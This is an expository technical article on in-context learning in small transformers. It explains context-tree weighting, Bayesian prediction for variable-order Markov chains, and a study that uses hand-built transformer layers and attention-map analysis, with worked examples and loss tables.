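# Hand-built transformer layers as a test of how transformers predict in context

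## In-context learning, Bayesian prediction and the idea of replacing layers

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and gives, at every position, a probability for each possible next symbol. Large language models are transformers, but researchers also train very small ones on artificial random sequences, because they know how those sequences were generated and can work out the best possible prediction. The Bayesian predictor makes this prediction by averaging the predictions of all the sources that could have produced the sequence, weighting each source by its probability given the symbols so far. Trained transformers can get very close to the Bayesian predictor. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured gaps below 0.01 bits per symbol for their largest models.

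A transformer whose predictions nearly match those of the Bayesian predictor may be doing the same computation or a different one. To investigate, one can write some layers by hand so that they compute known pieces of the Bayesian answer, then compare a model that contains them with an ordinary trained one. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024) did this in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning ...* for random sources in which the number of past symbols that matter for predicting the next one varies along the sequence. They posted the preprint in October 2024 and presented the work that year at a NeurIPS workshop on compression, as *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context*. The paper later got its present title, under which it was published at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics (Zhou, Tian and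 Diggavi, 2026).

### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture, which was designed for translation. The models relevant here use only its decoder half, in which each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

The network first turns symbols into vectors. Each symbol of the alphabet has a vector called the token embedding, and each position in the sequence has another called the position embedding, which gives the network access to the order of the symbols. The network then carries one vector per position from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every part of a layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. This addition is called the residual connection,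 and it keeps whatever one layer writes available to all later layers unless one of them erases it.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

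$$b_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, and one more matrix combines their outputs. The feed-forward part then applies a matrix, a simple nonlinear function such as "set negative numbers to zero", and a second matrix to the vector at each position separately. It has no access to other positions, but it can do arithmetic on the information the heads have gathered from them. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax convert the vector at each position into probabilities for the next symbol.

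Suppose the sequence so far is a b a c a b a, the query at the last position encodes "a", and the key at each position encodes the symbol just before it, which an earlier layer has copied there. The head's scores are then high at exactly the positions that follow an earlier a. If the values encode the symbols at those positions (b, c, b), the head outputs their average, which is two thirds b and one third c. People call this kind of head a statistical induction head. Its output is a set of proportions because softmax weights always add up to one. If the sequence had contained thirty earlier a's, twenty followed by b and ten by c, the output would be the same. The output therefore doesn't show the number of observations, and a network that needs this number must recover it in some other way.

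### Learning from the context with fixed weights

In *Transformers Learn Variable-Order Markov Chains In-context*, a set of slides on the same study, Tian (2025) describes in-context learning as learning from examples in the context window without updating the network's weights. This is necessary because every training sequence comes from a new source with its own random parameters, so memorising one source's parameters in the weights doesn't help with the next. As Feder and Urbanke explain, a model can learn from training only what the sources have in common, which is the family they belong to and the prior (the distribution from which their parameters are drawn). It has to learn the details of a new source from the sequence itself.

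Suppose a coin's probability of showing "1" is either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds. Those odds are the prior. After a single 1, the posterior (the updated probability) that the bias is 0.8 rises to 0.8, and the Bayesian prediction for another 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two 1s in a row, the prediction is about 0.76. If the bias could instead be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, the same observations would give 0.67 and 0.75. Using the right prior therefore improves predictions by a measurable amount, and Feder and Urbanke tested whether transformers learn the prior they are trained on. They trained one two-layer model on each prior and tested both on the same sequences, from coins biased 0.2 or 0.8. The total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the model trained on the two-point prior. The difference between the two Bayesian predictors was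 2.290 bits.

For a general family of sources with parameters $\theta$ and prior $\pi$, the Bayesian predictor first assigns a probability to the whole sequence and then gets its next-symbol prediction as a ratio:

$$Q_B(x_1\ldots x_n)=\int P_\theta(x_1\ldots x_n)\,\pi(d\theta), \qquad Q_B(b\mid x_1\ldots x_t)=\frac{Q_B(x_1\ldots x_t\,b)}{Q_B(x_1\ldots x_t)}$$

The "bits" in these comparisons are units of log loss. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came next incurs a loss of $\log(1/p)$, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store that symbol in about $\log(1/p)$ units of code, so the average log loss per symbol is also the compression rate an ideal compressor would achieve with those predictions. For an alphabet of three symbols, uniform guessing gives a loss of $\ln 3$, about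 1.10 nats per symbol. Zhou and colleagues plot the rate at every position in the context window, and they count a transformer as an efficient learner only if it keeps up with the optimum throughout the window, not just after a very long sequence.

Training minimises log loss, and this is why one should expect a trained transformer to end up near the Bayesian predictor whatever goes on inside it. For any predictor $Q$,

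$$\text{expected loss of } Q \;=\; \text{expected loss of } Q_B \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(Q_B\,\|\,Q)\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. The reason is simple. Averaged over all the sources that fit the past, the next symbol really does have the distribution $Q_B$, and any other forecast pays for the difference. The identity depends on the test sequences coming from the same prior as the training sequences. It also doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size, trained for a given time, will get to the minimum.

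A gap close to zero therefore means that the transformer and the Bayesian predictor must give nearly the same probabilities on typical sequences. It reveals much less about how the transformer computes them. As Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." For the coin with the uniform prior, the integral above works out to $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ tosses. One program could approximate this by keeping a table of a thousand possible biases and updating the probability of each after every toss. Another could count the ones, add one and divide by $n+2$. Their predictions would be practically indistinguishable, but only the first program holds anything one would naturally call a posterior over biases.

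*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues for using artificial sources because nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so nobody can tell real Bayesian computation there from a learned heuristic that happens to do well. With an artificial source, the exact target is available at every position, but researchers still have to find out how the network arrives at it.

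### Fixed-order and variable-order Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on a limited stretch of the past, called the context. In a chain of fixed order $k$, the context is always the last $k$ symbols. An alphabet of three symbols gives $3^k$ possible contexts, each with its own distribution for the next symbol.

If the learner knows the order, the Bayesian predictor is easy to write down. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives the rule for contexts whose distributions are drawn independently from a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior over sets of probabilities. The predictor counts what has followed the current context so far, adds a constant $\alpha$ to each count, and divides by the new total. For the sequence a b a c a b a, with order one and $\alpha = 1/2$, it gives 0.56 for b, 0.33 for c and 0.11 for a, which has not yet followed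 an a. In the longer sequence, with thirty earlier a's, the probability of another a falls to 0.016. The correct predictions differ even though the proportions are the same, so exact prediction requires the counts even when the order is known. Once the sequence is long, the proportions alone give nearly the right prediction. Transformers do well on this task. In the experiments of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), the loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch of training, then dropped suddenly, and all the models finished near the Bayesian optimum.

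Variable-order Markov chains allow the length of the relevant past to vary. Zhou and colleagues motivate them with ordinary text, where "variety" is likely after "useful in a wide" regardless of how the sentence began, while other words depend on a longer or shorter run of preceding words. According to *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020), Jorma Rissanen introduced these models in the 1980s as tree sources.

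Zhou and colleagues use an example with the alphabet {a, b, c} and five contexts: b, c, aa, ba and ca, each written with the older symbol first. If the last symbol was b or c, that symbol alone determines the distribution of the next one. If the last symbol was a, the distribution also depends on the symbol before it, so a history ending in c, a uses the distribution for ca. The contexts are the leaves of a tree whose root has three branches, one for each possible last symbol, and only the branch for a splits again. For the source to be well defined, no context may be a suffix of another (a suffix being the last few symbols of a string), and every sufficiently long history must end in exactly one context. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) states the same requirement in terms of the tree: any node that splits must have a branch for every symbol.

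This source could also be described as a chain of fixed order two, with nine contexts instead of five. Three of the nine (ab, bb and cb) would then share one distribution, as would the three ending in c. The description would be correct but redundant, which matters when a learner has limited data. Tian's slides set out the dilemma in choosing a suffix length. A learner that assumes too short a suffix pools what followed aa, ba and ca whenever it sees an a, and no amount of data will separate them. If the assumed suffix is too long, the learner has fewer observations for each context. The largest trees in the study have depth five, and a learner that always used five symbols would divide its observations of what follows b among 81 tallies, even where one would do.

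The Bayesian predictor for this problem has to average over possible trees as well as over the distributions at their leaves. Context-tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm, does this exactly under a particular prior, and its answer has a form that a transformer might imitate. For a history ending in c, a and a maximum depth of two, there are three candidate predictions: one from the overall symbol counts, one from what followed a, and one from what followed ca. The Bayesian answer is an average of the three, each weighted by the probability that its suffix length is the one that matters. Heads like the one described above can supply inputs for the three predictions. The weights are harder to compute, and the counts matter most in that step.

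### Three different tests with hand-built layers

Zhou and colleagues "replaced" layers when they designed the model, before training. They wrote the first stages of the network by hand, kept them fixed, and trained the remaining parts around them. They trained the ordinary transformer used for comparison separately, and never removed layers from it or added any.

In the label "TF m-n" for these hybrid models, m is the number of constructed layers and n the number of ordinary trained ones, so TF 0-2 is a normal two-layer transformer. Even in TF 2-0, the feed-forward part of the second layer and the output layer learn from data. Such an experiment can show whether the quantities that the constructed layers supply are enough for the trained parts to predict well, and how much worse the predictions become when the experimenter withholds one of those quantities. But the trained parts adapt to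 whatever input they get, so a hybrid could predict well even if the ordinary transformer uses entirely different quantities.

In a wholly constructed model, a researcher sets every weight by hand, or proves that suitable weights exist, and compares the result with a trained network. If the constructed model predicts as well as the Bayesian predictor, then the architecture can implement the algorithm. This is especially useful to know when the construction needs no more layers or heads than real models have. But the comparison doesn't examine the trained weights, and most functions can be computed with many different weight settings, so it doesn't show that the trained network works the same way. The Zhou study also contains a construction of this kind, in the form of a mathematical proof.

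A more direct test would replace a head or a layer of a trained network with a constructed one and leave all the other weights unchanged. If the network still works, that is considerably stronger evidence about the trained model, because the other weights were trained alongside the original part and have not adjusted to the new one. A failure is harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The directions in which a trained network stores a quantity are therefore largely arbitrary, and a constructed layer could compute the right counts but ruin the predictions by writing them along the wrong directions. The replacement would first need a map from the constructed layer's coordinates to the network's own, but a flexible enough map fitted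 to data can end up doing part of the computation itself.

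## The target algorithm: context-tree weighting

All of these tests need an exact target for the hand-built parts to compute. For variable-order Markov chains, the target is context-tree weighting (CTW), which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens developed in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995) to compress binary data. CTW averages over all the trees that could have produced the sequence, whereas the standard approach at the time was to estimate from the past symbols which context currently applied and then predict from that context alone.

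### The tree and the distributions at its leaves

A learner that meets a new source doesn't know the shape of the context tree or the next-symbol distribution at each leaf. If it knew the tree, it could apply the add-$\alpha$ rule for fixed-order chains to each leaf separately. The shape is harder to learn because there are so many possible trees. A tree is either a single leaf or a root with a smaller tree on every branch. With three symbols, there are therefore 2 trees of depth at most one, $2^3+1=9$ of depth at most two, and $9^3+1=730$ of depth at most three. At depth five, the largest that Zhou and colleagues used, there are about $6\times10^{25}$.

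Fixing the suffix length in advance would avoid this search, but the suffix could again be too short or too long. On the sequence a b a b a b ..., a learner that uses no past symbols as context loses about one bit per symbol, however much data it has, while one that uses the previous symbol soon predicts almost perfectly.

The extra loss from using too long a suffix grows with the number of probabilities the learner has to estimate. *Bayesian Context Trees* gives an example of a three-symbol source whose longest context is five symbols but whose tree has only 13 leaves. Each leaf needs two free probabilities, since the third follows from them, for a total of 26. A chain of fixed order five has 243 contexts and needs 486. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona, 2011) cites a lower bound by Rissanen on the extra loss. Over a sequence of length $T$,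 a predictor that has to work for every source with $K$ free parameters loses about $K\log T/2T$ more per symbol than one that already knows the source. For 1,536 symbols, the longest context window in the transformer experiments, this is about 0.09 bits per symbol with 26 parameters. With 486 parameters the formula gives 1.67 bits, which can't be right, since uniform guessing over three symbols loses only 1.58. The formula is meant for long sequences, and 1,536 symbols provide only about six observations per context for the fixed-order chain.

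### The prior

Averaging over both unknowns requires a prior over both. CTW's prior on trees is a random growth process that starts at the root. Each node becomes a leaf with probability $\lambda$, or splits with probability $1-\lambda$ into one branch for every symbol of the alphabet. The new nodes independently do the same, except that any node at the maximum depth $D$ always becomes a leaf. Every leaf then gets its own next-symbol distribution, drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$ for each symbol.

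The prior probability of a tree $T$ is therefore a product with one factor for each random decision:

$$\pi(T)=(1-\lambda)^{\text{number of nodes that split}}\;\lambda^{\text{number of leaves above depth }D}$$

The tree with contexts b, c, aa, ba and ca has two nodes that split and five leaves. If $D=5$ and $\lambda=0.15$, its prior probability is $0.85^2\times0.15^5$, or about 0.00005.

Zhou and colleagues used $\lambda=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.5$ for their main experiments. For any history, the prior probability that the relevant suffix has length $l$ is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^l$ when $l$ is below $D$, and $(1-\lambda)^D$ when $l=D$. This gives a 15% chance that no past symbol matters and a 44% chance that all five do. Statisticians usually want to favour small trees. *Bayesian Context Trees* recommends a stopping probability of 0.75 for three symbols, which would reduce the 44% to 0.1%. The sources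 in the transformer experiments are much deeper than this default would typically produce, but short contexts are still common enough that a good predictor has to allow for them.

### The recursion and the optimality theorem

CTW works with every string $s$ of length up to $D$, including the empty string at the root. Let $n_s(q)$ be the number of times symbol $q$ has followed $s$, let $N_s$ be the sum of these counts, and let $A$ be the size of the alphabet. The first quantity at each node is the estimated probability $P_e(s)$. This is the probability of all the symbols that followed $s$, on the assumption that they came from a single distribution with the Dirichlet prior:

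$$P_e(s)=\frac{\Gamma(A\alpha)}{\Gamma(A\alpha+N_s)}\prod_{q}\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+n_s(q))}{\Gamma(\alpha)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. An easier way to calculate the same number is to take the symbols that followed $s$ one at a time, use the add-$\alpha$ rule to predict each from the earlier ones, and multiply the resulting probabilities. If the alphabet is {a, b}, $\alpha=0.5$ and three b's in a row have followed $s$, the result is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac56=0.3125$. The order of the symbols doesn't affect the product, so CTW needs only their counts.

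The second quantity is the weighted probability $P_w(s)$. CTW computes it from the deepest nodes upwards:

$$P_w(s)=\begin{cases}P_e(s) & \text{if } s \text{ has length } D,\\[4pt] \lambda P_e(s)+(1-\lambda)\displaystyle\prod_{q}P_w(qs) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $qs$ is the string $s$ with one older symbol $q$ in front. The first term covers the possibility that $s$ is a leaf. The second covers the possibility that it splits, in which case each of its children accounts for its own share of the data.

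The recursion covers all the trees because a product of sums expands into a sum of products. With $D=1$ there are two trees, and the root value has one term for each. At greater depths, each factor in the product is a sum over the possible subtrees at that child. Multiplying the factors out gives one term for every combination of subtrees, so the root value has one term for every tree. Each term is the tree's prior probability times the probability of the data under that tree, since each symbol in the data belongs to exactly one leaf. For three symbols and depth five, a calculation at 364 nodes adds up about $6\times10^{25}$ trees.

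The optimality theorem states this for the root:

$$P_w(\text{root})=\sum_{T}\pi(T)\int P(x_1\ldots x_n\mid T,p)\,\pi(dp\mid T)$$

where $p$ stands for the leaf distributions and the $D$ symbols before $x_1$ count as given. The right-hand side is the Bayesian predictor's probability $Q_B$ for the whole sequence. Willems and colleagues proved that the root value is a mixture over all tree models, for binary alphabets and $\lambda=1/2$. *Bayesian Context Trees* contains the proof for any finite alphabet and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the transformer experiments need this general version, because they use three symbols and $\lambda=0.15$.

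The theorem guarantees the lowest expected loss when the sources come from the prior. Willems and colleagues also derived a guarantee for each individual binary sequence, which separates the costs of the two unknowns. Take a source with the contexts 00, 10 and 1, and let $D=3$. One can describe its tree in five bits by writing 1 for each node that splits and 0 for each leaf, and with $\lambda=1/2$ the prior probability of the tree is exactly $2^{-5}$. Not knowing the tree therefore costs CTW at most five bits in total, however long the sequence. Not knowing the three leaf distributions costs at most

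$$3\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{n}{3}+1\right)\text{ bits}$$

after $n$ symbols, once $n$ is at least three. For $n=1000$ this is 15.6 bits. The two unknowns together cost no more than about 0.02 bits per symbol, and most of that comes from the leaf distributions. An actual compressor adds up to two bits for the coding itself.

### Prediction as a blend of suffix lengths

In its original form CTW gives probabilities for whole sequences. To predict the next symbol from it, one appends a candidate symbol to the sequence, updates the root value and divides by the old one. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prediction in a form that is closer to what a transformer can do. Let $s_l$ be the last $l$ symbols of the sequence. Then

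$$P(x_{n+1}=a\mid x_1\ldots x_n)=\sum_{l=0}^{D}\omega_l\;\frac{n_{s_l}(a)+\alpha}{N_{s_l}+A\alpha}$$

The fraction is the smoothed frequency of $a$ after the suffix of length $l$, and $\omega_l$ is the blending weight of that length. In any tree, exactly one of the suffixes $s_0,\ldots,s_D$ is a leaf, and $\omega_l$ is the posterior probability that this leaf is $s_l$. All trees with $s_l$ as a leaf give the same prediction at this point in the sequence, even if they differ elsewhere, so the sum over trees reduces to $D+1$ terms.

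The weights follow from a recursion for the log ratio of successive ones, together with the condition that they add up to one:

$$\ln\omega_l-\ln\omega_{l-1}=\ln(1-\lambda)-\mathbb{1}_{l=D}\ln\lambda+\ln P_e(s_l)-\ln P_e(s_{l-1})+\sum_q\ln P_w(qs_{l-1})-\ln P_w(s_l)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{l=D}$ is one at the maximum depth and zero elsewhere. It is needed because a node at depth $D$ stops with certainty, not with probability $\lambda$. The sum over $q$ includes $s_l$, and the last term removes it, leaving only the siblings of $s_l$ (the other children of $s_{l-1}$).

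Without the logarithms, the formula compares two explanations of the symbols that have followed a in a history ending in c, a. If a is a leaf, those symbols all came from one distribution, and their probability is $P_e(\text{a})$. If a splits and ca is a leaf, their probability is $P_e(\text{ca})\times P_w(\text{aa})\times P_w(\text{ba})$. The ratio of $\omega_2$ to $\omega_1$ is the second probability divided by the first, times the prior odds.

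The correct weight for ca therefore depends on what followed aa and ba, although neither matches the end of the current sequence. Attention heads that collect only the symbols after earlier occurrences of a and of ca don't provide this information. Subtracting the counts for ca from those for a gives the combined counts for aa and ba, but the exact formula needs them separately. With a two-symbol alphabet, each context would have only one sibling, so subtraction would be enough at the deepest level.

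Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis (2022) proved the formula for the blend over suffix lengths in *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees*, two years before Zhou and colleagues derived it in a different way and described their representation as novel. The 2022 paper showed that the posterior over trees is a growth process of the same kind as the prior, except that node $s$ stops with probability $\lambda P_e(s)/P_w(s)$ instead of $\lambda$. The weight $\omega_l$ is then the probability of following the current suffix from the root without stopping at $s_0,\ldots,s_{l-1}$ and then stopping at $s_l$, which is a product of the probabilities at each node. Zhou and colleagues built their transformer layers around an equivalent version that uses log-ratios to replace these products with sums.

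The blended form suits a transformer mainly because the blending weights don't depend on the next symbol. The transformer can compute one set of weights from the past and apply it to $D+1$ vectors of smoothed frequencies to get the whole distribution. If it used the ratio of root values instead, it would have to repeat the update for each candidate symbol, and much of that work would be identical.

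### A worked example

In this example, the alphabet is {a, b}, with $D=1$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.5$. The initial symbol is a, followed by b a b a b a. Every a except the last is followed by b, so the counts for context a are zero a's and three b's. Every b is followed by a, so the counts for context b are three a's and zero b's. The root counts are three a's and three b's.

The estimated probability is 0.3125 for context a, by the product worked out above, and the same for context b by symmetry. At the root, the six predictions made without any context multiply to

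$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac38\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac5{12}=0.00488$$

The weighted probability at the root is then

$$P_w(\text{root})=0.5\times0.00488+0.5\times0.3125\times0.3125=0.00244+0.04883=0.05127$$

The first term belongs to the tree without branches and the second to the tree that splits. Their shares of the total, 1/21 and 20/21, are the blending weights for lengths 0 and 1. The log-ratio recursion gives the same answer. Since $\lambda=1-\lambda$, the prior terms cancel, leaving $\ln(0.3125\times0.3125/0.00488)=\ln 20$.

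The last symbol is a. The smoothed frequency of b is $(3+0.5)/(6+1)=0.5$ at the root and $(3+0.5)/(3+1)=0.875$ after a. The prediction is

$$P(\text{b})=\tfrac1{21}\times0.5+\tfrac{20}{21}\times0.875=\tfrac67\approx0.857$$

The same two weights, applied to the frequencies of a (0.5 and 0.125), give $P(\text{a})=1/7$.

The original method gives the same result. When a b is appended to the sequence, the estimated probability for context a becomes $0.3125\times0.875=0.2734$, and the one at the root becomes $0.00488\times0.5=0.00244$. The new root value is $0.5\times0.00244+0.5\times0.2734\times0.3125=0.04395$, and dividing it by the previous value gives $0.04395/0.05127$, which is again 6/7. Getting the probability of a this way requires appending an a instead and repeating the update.

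The example also shows why the counts matter so much for the weights. Suppose the sequence stops earlier, or goes on alternating for two more symbols:

| Symbols after the initial a | Odds of length 1 against length 0 | Weight on length 1 | Predicted probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 6 to 1 | 0.857 | 0.786 |
| 6 | 20 to 1 | 0.952 | 0.857 |
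| 8 | 70 to 1 | 0.986 | 0.894 |

From the second row on, the observed proportions stay the same. Half of all the symbols are b's, b always follows a, and a always follows b. A predictor with only these proportions would have no basis for giving length 1 a weight of 0.667 in one row and 0.986 in another.

The odds rise quickly here because the previous symbol strongly affects the next one. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis worked out how such odds behave for any source in which every symbol has some chance of following every context. If one more past symbol changes the distribution of the next, the evidence for using it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The rate depends on how often the context occurs and on the mutual information between the extra symbol and the next one, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. If the extra symbol is irrelevant, the evidence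 against using it grows only as a power of the length, roughly the square for a three-symbol alphabet and the square root for a two-symbol alphabet. CTW therefore rules out a suffix that is too short much faster than one that is too long. In the limit, it puts all the weight on the smallest tree that describes the source, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

### The fixed-order baselines

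Zhou and colleagues also compared their transformers with two older prediction methods that do not estimate which suffix length matters. Kneser–Ney smoothing starts with the longest suffix it uses, subtracts a fixed discount from each count, and gives the freed probability to the prediction from the next shorter suffix, which it computes the same way. Prediction by partial matching (PPM) uses the longest suffix's counts to predict symbols that have already followed that suffix. It reserves an "escape" probability for all other symbols, which it predicts from the next shorter suffix.

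Both methods use several suffix lengths, as CTW does, but they fall back on a shorter suffix for a different reason. They do so when the long suffix has little data, whether or not its older symbols affect what comes next. Once every long suffix has occurred more than a few times, both methods make almost the same predictions as a fixed-order chain.

PPM is nevertheless a strong method on real data. Begleiter and colleagues compared six algorithms on proteins, English text and music, and PPM and a variant of CTW had the lowest average log loss. CTW's guaranteed advantage applies to sources drawn from its own prior, like those in the transformer experiments. On those sources, the baselines show how well a network could predict if it collected statistics for suffixes up to a fixed length but never inferred which length applied.

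## Observation: loss and attention patterns of trained transformers

Zhou and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with no constructed layers, on variable-order Markov chains and measured how close their predictions came to those of CTW. They also examined the trained networks' attention heads for signs of how the networks make these predictions.

### Training on random context trees

The training data came from 20,000 random context trees over three symbols. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues drew the trees from CTW's prior, with $\lambda=0.15$, $\alpha=0.5$ and a maximum depth $D$ of up to five. They generated 5,120 symbols from each tree and cut them into ten training sequences of 512 symbols, or three of 1,536 when $D=5$.

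Deeper trees need a longer window because they have many more leaves. Under this prior, the average tree has about 18 leaves when $D=3$ and about 118 when $D=5$. If a sequence visited all leaves equally often, one window would contain about 28 observations per leaf when $D=3$ but only about 13 when $D=5$, even though the window is three times as long.

The networks had one to six layers, with eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Training took four to six hours per network and stopped after 100 passes through the data, or sooner if 15 passes brought no improvement. Each network trained on the same sequences many times, but memorising them would not have helped in the tests, which used new trees (2,048 in the 2024 version of the study and 8,192 in the published one). Zhou and colleagues also tried other values of the Dirichlet parameter, and the results did not seem to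 depend on it.

### How close the networks come to the optimum

The 2024 version gives these average compression rates:

| Predictor | Rate, $D=3$ | Gap to CTW | Rate, $D=5$ | Gap to CTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.9368 | 0.2203 | 0.9661 | 0.2261 |
| Two layers | 0.7297 | 0.0132 | 0.7569 | 0.0169 |
| Four layers | 0.7220 | 0.0055 | 0.7440 | 0.0040 |
| CTW | 0.7165 | – | 0.7400 | – |

The one-layer network does only slightly better than a predictor that uses only the overall symbol frequencies. This is expected, because a statistical induction head needs an earlier layer to prepare its keys. Adding a second layer removes 94% of the one-layer network's gap at $D=3$ and 93% at $D=5$. Increasing the depth to four layers removes more than half of the remaining gap at $D=3$ and about three quarters at $D=5$. Zhou and colleagues saw little improvement beyond four layers.

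The table in the study has no unit, but one can work it out from the prior. A predictor that already knew the source would still lose the entropy of the leaf distribution that applies. For a distribution drawn from the Dirichlet prior, the expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[H]=\psi(A\alpha+1)-\psi(\alpha+1)=\psi(2.5)-\psi(1.5)=\tfrac{2}{3}\text{ nat}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. This is 0.96 bits. If the rates were in bits, CTW, which has to learn the source, would do far better than a predictor that knew it. The comparison is rough, because sequences visit some leaves more often than others, but this could hardly account for such a large difference. The one-layer rate also makes more sense in nats. For the overall symbol frequencies to have an entropy of only 0.94 bits, one symbol would have to make up about 80% of a typical sequence. The rates are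 therefore almost certainly in nats. The four-layer gaps are then 0.008 bits at $D=3$ and 0.006 bits at $D=5$, similar to the gaps of under 0.01 bits that Feder and Urbanke measured for their largest models.

Zhou and colleagues plotted the loss at every position for $D=5$, because an average over the window could hide a network that starts badly and catches up later. The networks with two or more layers stayed fairly close to CTW throughout. Kneser–Ney smoothing did not, even with a tuned discount. Its loss levelled off above the optimum when its longest suffix was shorter than the deepest contexts in the tree, and it was still inefficient late in the window when the suffix was long enough. Prediction by partial matching behaved the same way. Both baselines also handle small counts crudely, which raises their loss early in the window, so the later positions are better evidence that the transformers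 adapt the suffix length in some way.

How they do so is harder to infer from the loss. Because the test sources come from the prior, each gap equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between CTW's predictions and the network's. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a divergence of $d$ nats differ by at most $\sqrt{d/2}$ in the probability of any event. The average difference is therefore at most about 0.05 for the four-layer networks and 0.08 to 0.09 for the two-layer networks.

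These differences are consistent with fairly large errors in the blending weights. In the worked example with the alternating sequence b a b a b a, CTW puts a weight of 0.952 on suffix length 1 and predicts b with probability 0.857. A network that used a weight of 0.85 would predict b with probability 0.819, which would increase its expected loss by 0.0053 nats, about the average gap of the four-layer network at $D=3$. Where the suffix lengths give more similar predictions, even larger errors in the weights would increase the loss by less.

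### Networks without feed-forward parts

For fixed-order chains, attention heads are nearly enough by themselves. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* gives a two-layer construction without feed-forward parts, using one head that copies the preceding symbol and one statistical induction head. Its small flaw is that it outputs probabilities, while the final softmax needs their logarithms. The paper therefore rescales the output linearly, which in practice comes close to the optimal loss.

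Zhou and colleagues tested whether such networks can also learn variable-order chains. Attention-only networks did considerably worse than both CTW and a full four-layer transformer. They also tried two single-head designs based on work by Rajaraman and colleagues, who had found that two-layer transformers with one head per layer could learn chains of order four or more. The two-layer design did especially badly on variable-order chains, and a three-layer single-head network without feed-forward parts also did poorly.

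The known mechanism for fixed-order chains therefore can't be the whole explanation. Variable-order chains also require blending weights, which in CTW depend on log-gamma functions of the counts. A feed-forward network can approximate these functions, but averaging values in attention doesn't produce them.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what attention-only networks could do in principle. Removing the feed-forward parts also makes a network smaller, and training may fail to find weights that would implement a solution. The result also does not rule out statistical induction heads in the full transformers.

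### What the attention maps contain

An attention map is a grid with a row for each query position and a column for each position it can attend to, with each cell shaded by attention weight. In the first two layers of their trained transformers, Zhou and colleagues found heads with stripes parallel to the diagonal and a few cells below it. A stripe two cells below the diagonal means that every position attends to the one two steps back, regardless of the symbols there. Such a head can copy an earlier symbol into the current position. Several of these heads can give each position a record of its own suffix, which heads in later layers can then compare with other suffixes.

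Some of the stripes are several cells wide, so the head copies a mixture of neighbouring symbols, which Zhou and colleagues call a "soft" suffix. If a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the last two symbols, the histories c, a and a, c produce the same vector, and a later head that used only this vector would pool their data. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two vectors would differ, but less clearly than if the network had copied the symbols separately. CTW keeps exact counts for ca and ac. A network with blurred suffixes may use a rougher version of these counts or combine several heads to undo the blurring, and the maps are compatible with both.

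From the second layer up, some heads have scattered spots in their attention maps instead of stripes. Zhou and colleagues examined one of these heads at query positions 350 and 362 and found that it attended to exactly the positions where the last three symbols were the same as at the query. If all 27 three-symbol suffixes were equally common, there would be about 13 such positions for each query, so the match can't plausibly be a coincidence. Several other heads showed similar patterns with different suffix lengths. This is good evidence that the networks collect statistics for suffixes of more than one length, as the blended form of CTW requires.

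However, the weights on the matching places were not all equal. CTW counts every earlier occurrence of a suffix once. If a suffix has occurred three times, followed by b, c and b, equal weights give b a proportion of 0.67, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give it 0.70. Such differences could be noise that later layers correct, or they could carry information, for example if the head gives more weight to places where a fourth symbol also matches.

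The maps don't show how the networks calculate the blending weights. Much of that calculation probably happens in the feed-forward parts, which have no attention maps. The exact weights also require separate counts for sibling contexts, which heads that match only the current suffix don't collect. Zhou and colleagues modelled the first two layers of their constructed transformer on these maps, so its resemblance to the trained networks is partly by design and isn't a separate confirmation.

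### Attention patterns during training

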